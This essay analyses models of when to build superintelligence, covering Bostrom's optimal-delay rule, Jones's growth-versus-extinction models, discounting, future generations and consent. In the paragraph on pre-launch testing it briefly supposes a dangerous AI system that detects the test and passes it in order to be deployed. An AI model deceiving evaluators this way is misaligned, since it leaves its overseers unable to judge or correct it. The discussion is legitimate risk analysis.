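People can also build superintelligence later, after more research on safety. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year, and launching a superintelligence today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If people wait a year and reduce that risk by d, each person's chance of living to benefit changes from 0.8 to:

0.99 × (0.8 + d)

Waiting is better if d is more than about 0.8 percentage points. (Counting the extra year of ordinary life lowers this to about 0.7.)

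Bostrom's version lets the risk fall by a constant fraction each year. Let m₀ be the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful one, p₀ the risk today and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. If the launch happens at time t, a person can expect to live for:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is life before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m₁ years that follow. Maximising E gives a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to:

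p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Some of Bostrom's optimal delays are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary, and very slow progress often isn't worth waiting for, so the longest delays come in between.

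These figures depend on m₀, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 percent because a constant 1 in 40 chance of death each year gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But most people die old, so far fewer than 2.5 percent of those now alive will die next year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 0.75 percent a year. The rate will rise as today's population ages, but 1 percent is reasonable for the next decade or so. At that rate, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, people should wait until it reaches 8 percent instead of 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the optimal delay is then between eight and nine years instead of eight months. For moderate risks, the model therefore supports waiting much longer than its published tables suggest.

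Bostrom also expects a pause to help most just after AGI exists, when safety research would progress fastest because researchers could study the real system and get its help. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. A commenter on LessWrong called this the "Tokyo Drift strategy", meaning that people accelerate towards a cliff and pull the handbrake at the last second. The strategy only works if somebody can stop at that point, which is hard with a lead of only a few months over competitors. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers.

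In another version, developers test the system and launch it only if the results are good enough. A system with a risk r of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability r. If developers initially consider seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent equally likely, with an average of 50 percent, a single pass lowers the average to about 20 percent. But a system that detected the test and had the goal of being deployed could pass no matter how dangerous it was, so developers would learn nothing from the result.

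### What infinite wealth is worth

The economist Charles Jones started from wealth instead of lifespan. In the first model of Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, people use advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). People should continue until:

u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing per unit of additional consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where Jones values a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

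If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the right side is 10, so people should use AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount, consumption must grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling, a 57 percent increase can be enough, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the right side is 5, and people should stop immediately under either assumption about wellbeing. Jones says he made up the two risk figures for illustration, so how the answer changes is more informative than any single number.

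His second model has a one-off risk and includes a literal singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. A parameter γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, wellbeing is:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

People today get 6, and infinitely rich people would get 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, that gain would justify a risk of at most 1/7, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually provide most of that gain, which halves the figure to 7 percent.

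| Loss of value | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This greatly increases the risk worth taking, because a longer life directly offsets the risk of death, whereas someone who is already rich gains little from more money. So anyone who wants a singularity for its wealth should accept only a small risk, unless they think extra money remains unusually valuable to people who are already rich. Jones and Bostrom can justify much larger risks mainly because they assume people would live much longer.

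Jones leaves out safety research. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to let people reduce the risk by pausing or investing. Correcting a coding error in August 2025 revealed cases in which a pause is optimal. Jones values an average American life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, or two and a half years of consumption. He later addressed safety spending directly in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025).

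### When extra years count for less

The 96 percent threshold assumes that the thousandth year is worth as much as the first. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, as Bostrom points out. Suppose the value of living y more years is y^a. The threshold for going from 40 years to 1,000 is then:

1 − (40/1,000)^a

Bostrom sets *a* at 0.74, a middle value from health economics research, which makes the highest acceptable risk for the 1,000 years 91 percent. But that value also implies that people would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, and most people are surely more cautious than that. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent chance for the same doubling has an *a* of about 0.15, and by this formula should accept at most 39 percent for the 1,000 years.

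Discounting has a similar effect. If people value each year 3 percent less than the one before, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Bostrom's threshold then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent, or to 72 percent if life after a singularity would be twice as good.

Bostrom disputes the view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from more. He argues that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might end. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it can't show how they would feel about life at 900.

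Some outcomes may also be worse than death. Several readers on LessWrong worried that people could end up in permanent servitude. If one disaster in ten were as bad as 1,000 good years are good, the 96 percent threshold would fall to 87 percent, and if every disaster were that bad, it would fall to 48 percent.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered what follows if possible future people count as much as living ones. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars, that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support about 10^38 simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling it means about 10^29 fewer lives. With only ten billion biological people around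 each star, each second of delay would still mean more than 10^13 fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor hurrying. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, and one extra percentage point of extinction risk loses just as much. If only the present population counts, 1 percent of people die during a one-year delay, so the delay has to reduce a 20 percent risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. But the same delay loses only a billionth of the value of a billion-year future, so for that future it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by even one part in a billion.

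Waiting is also risky on this view, because a nuclear war or an engineered plague might end humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such background risks against the risk of launching AGI. Suppose the background risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, and safety work reduces the risk of launching by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's rule, with the background risk as the death rate, people should launch once the risk of launching falls to about 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept more.

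Jones finds that if AI only makes people rich, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change pushes the acceptable risk above 90 percent, since all later generations would live longer too. The second result depends on the assumption that people who refuse AI now will never lower the death rate by any other means, even over thousands of years. If they could get the same benefit a century later, they would lose only a tiny part of the long-run gain by refusing.

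Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes Bostrom's 2026 paper as a striking change from his cautious 2014 book. But he had already written in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people should put more emphasis on speed. The 2026 paper differs mainly in working out the numbers for that view and leaving future generations for later work.

Many of the critics on LessWrong objected to this omission. One compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as the whole truth, and was examining one part of a more complex ethics. A defender of the paper cited falling birth rates and weak climate policy to argue that most people care far more about their families and friends than about distant descendants. Most people probably do, but they can still think it matters whether future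 generations exist.

Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the delay in Bostrom's model. Another reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With Bostrom's own death rate and a 20 percent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to almost eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

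### Other routes and uncertain gains

All the thresholds based on longer life assume that people would not get the extra years otherwise. One critic complained that Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue and never estimates how likely it is. If ordinary medicine has a 30 percent chance of giving the woman in the first example her 1,000 years, she can expect 328 years on average without superintelligence, and her threshold falls to 67 percent.

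Others asked why the paper ignores cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that doctors can later revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make longer delays optimal, but added that few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. Under his rule, if medicine lowered m₀ to m₁, p* would be zero and no risk would be worth taking for longer life alone, though people might still accept some risk for a better life.

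Doubt about whether people can build a superintelligence leaves the threshold unchanged. It makes the harm and the benefit less likely by the same proportion, because a superintelligence that is never built can neither kill nor cure anyone. The doubt does make other projects, such as ordinary research on ageing, a better use of money.

A machine could also be powerful enough to kill everyone but unable to extend life much. This doubt lowers the threshold for acceptable risk, because people might take the risk for nothing. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a separate LessWrong post, notes that the paper assumes an aligned superintelligence could deliver biological immortality quickly, though the post's writer accepts that assumption.

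| What the woman believes | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Only a superintelligence can give her 1,000 years, and it certainly will if it doesn't kill her | 96% |
| Medicine has a 30% chance of doing so anyway | 67% |
| A superintelligence has a 5% chance of doing so, and medicine none | 55% |
| A superintelligence has a 1% chance of doing so, and medicine none | 19% |
| A superintelligence has a 50% chance and medicine an independent 30% chance | 51% |

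The same calculation applies if a superintelligence could extend life but its owners might not share the treatment. Someone who thinks she has a 5 percent chance of receiving it should accept a risk of at most 55 percent.

### Imposing the gamble on others

Kulveit, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom's analysis lets a utilitarian planner decide when to build superintelligence and ignores people's own preferences. People may want their children to live happily, or want to live in a world they understand, even if that means fewer years for themselves. Consent is also a problem for Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling adult wrongs him even if the odds are good. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, but building superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, none of whom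 could refuse if the others went ahead.

The best timing also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay helps her only if it cuts a 20 percent risk by more than 4 percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a cut of 0.06 points is enough. If research lowers the risk by one point a year, waiting helps only the younger person.

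Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore hurry more. This is a good reason to give their interests extra weight. A dying woman may also reasonably risk her own life on an untested drug, but being worse off doesn't entitle people to risk everyone else's lives.

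The reply is that delay also causes deaths, perhaps 60 million a year, and the people who will die haven't consented to wait. A rule that required everyone's consent would also let one person block any policy, including a ban on superintelligence. So consent can't mean unanimous agreement, and people who favour delay should admit that some people now alive might die because of it.

But this does not make launching and waiting morally equivalent. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and a company that launched a fatal machine would have killed people who could otherwise have lived for decades. Jones raises a related problem with his own model, which treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people think the two are different. If only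 10 percent died, the survivors could still rebuild and make different choices.

Societies do impose some risks without asking each person, as when they allow aircraft to fly over houses. Those risks are tiny, the people under the flight path can vote for the politicians who regulate airlines, and many of them also fly. A 10 percent chance of extinction is far larger, and a launch in one country would endanger billions of people who have no vote there. To justify a launch on similar grounds, developers would have to make the risk far smaller and win agreement well beyond their own country, and both would probably take years.
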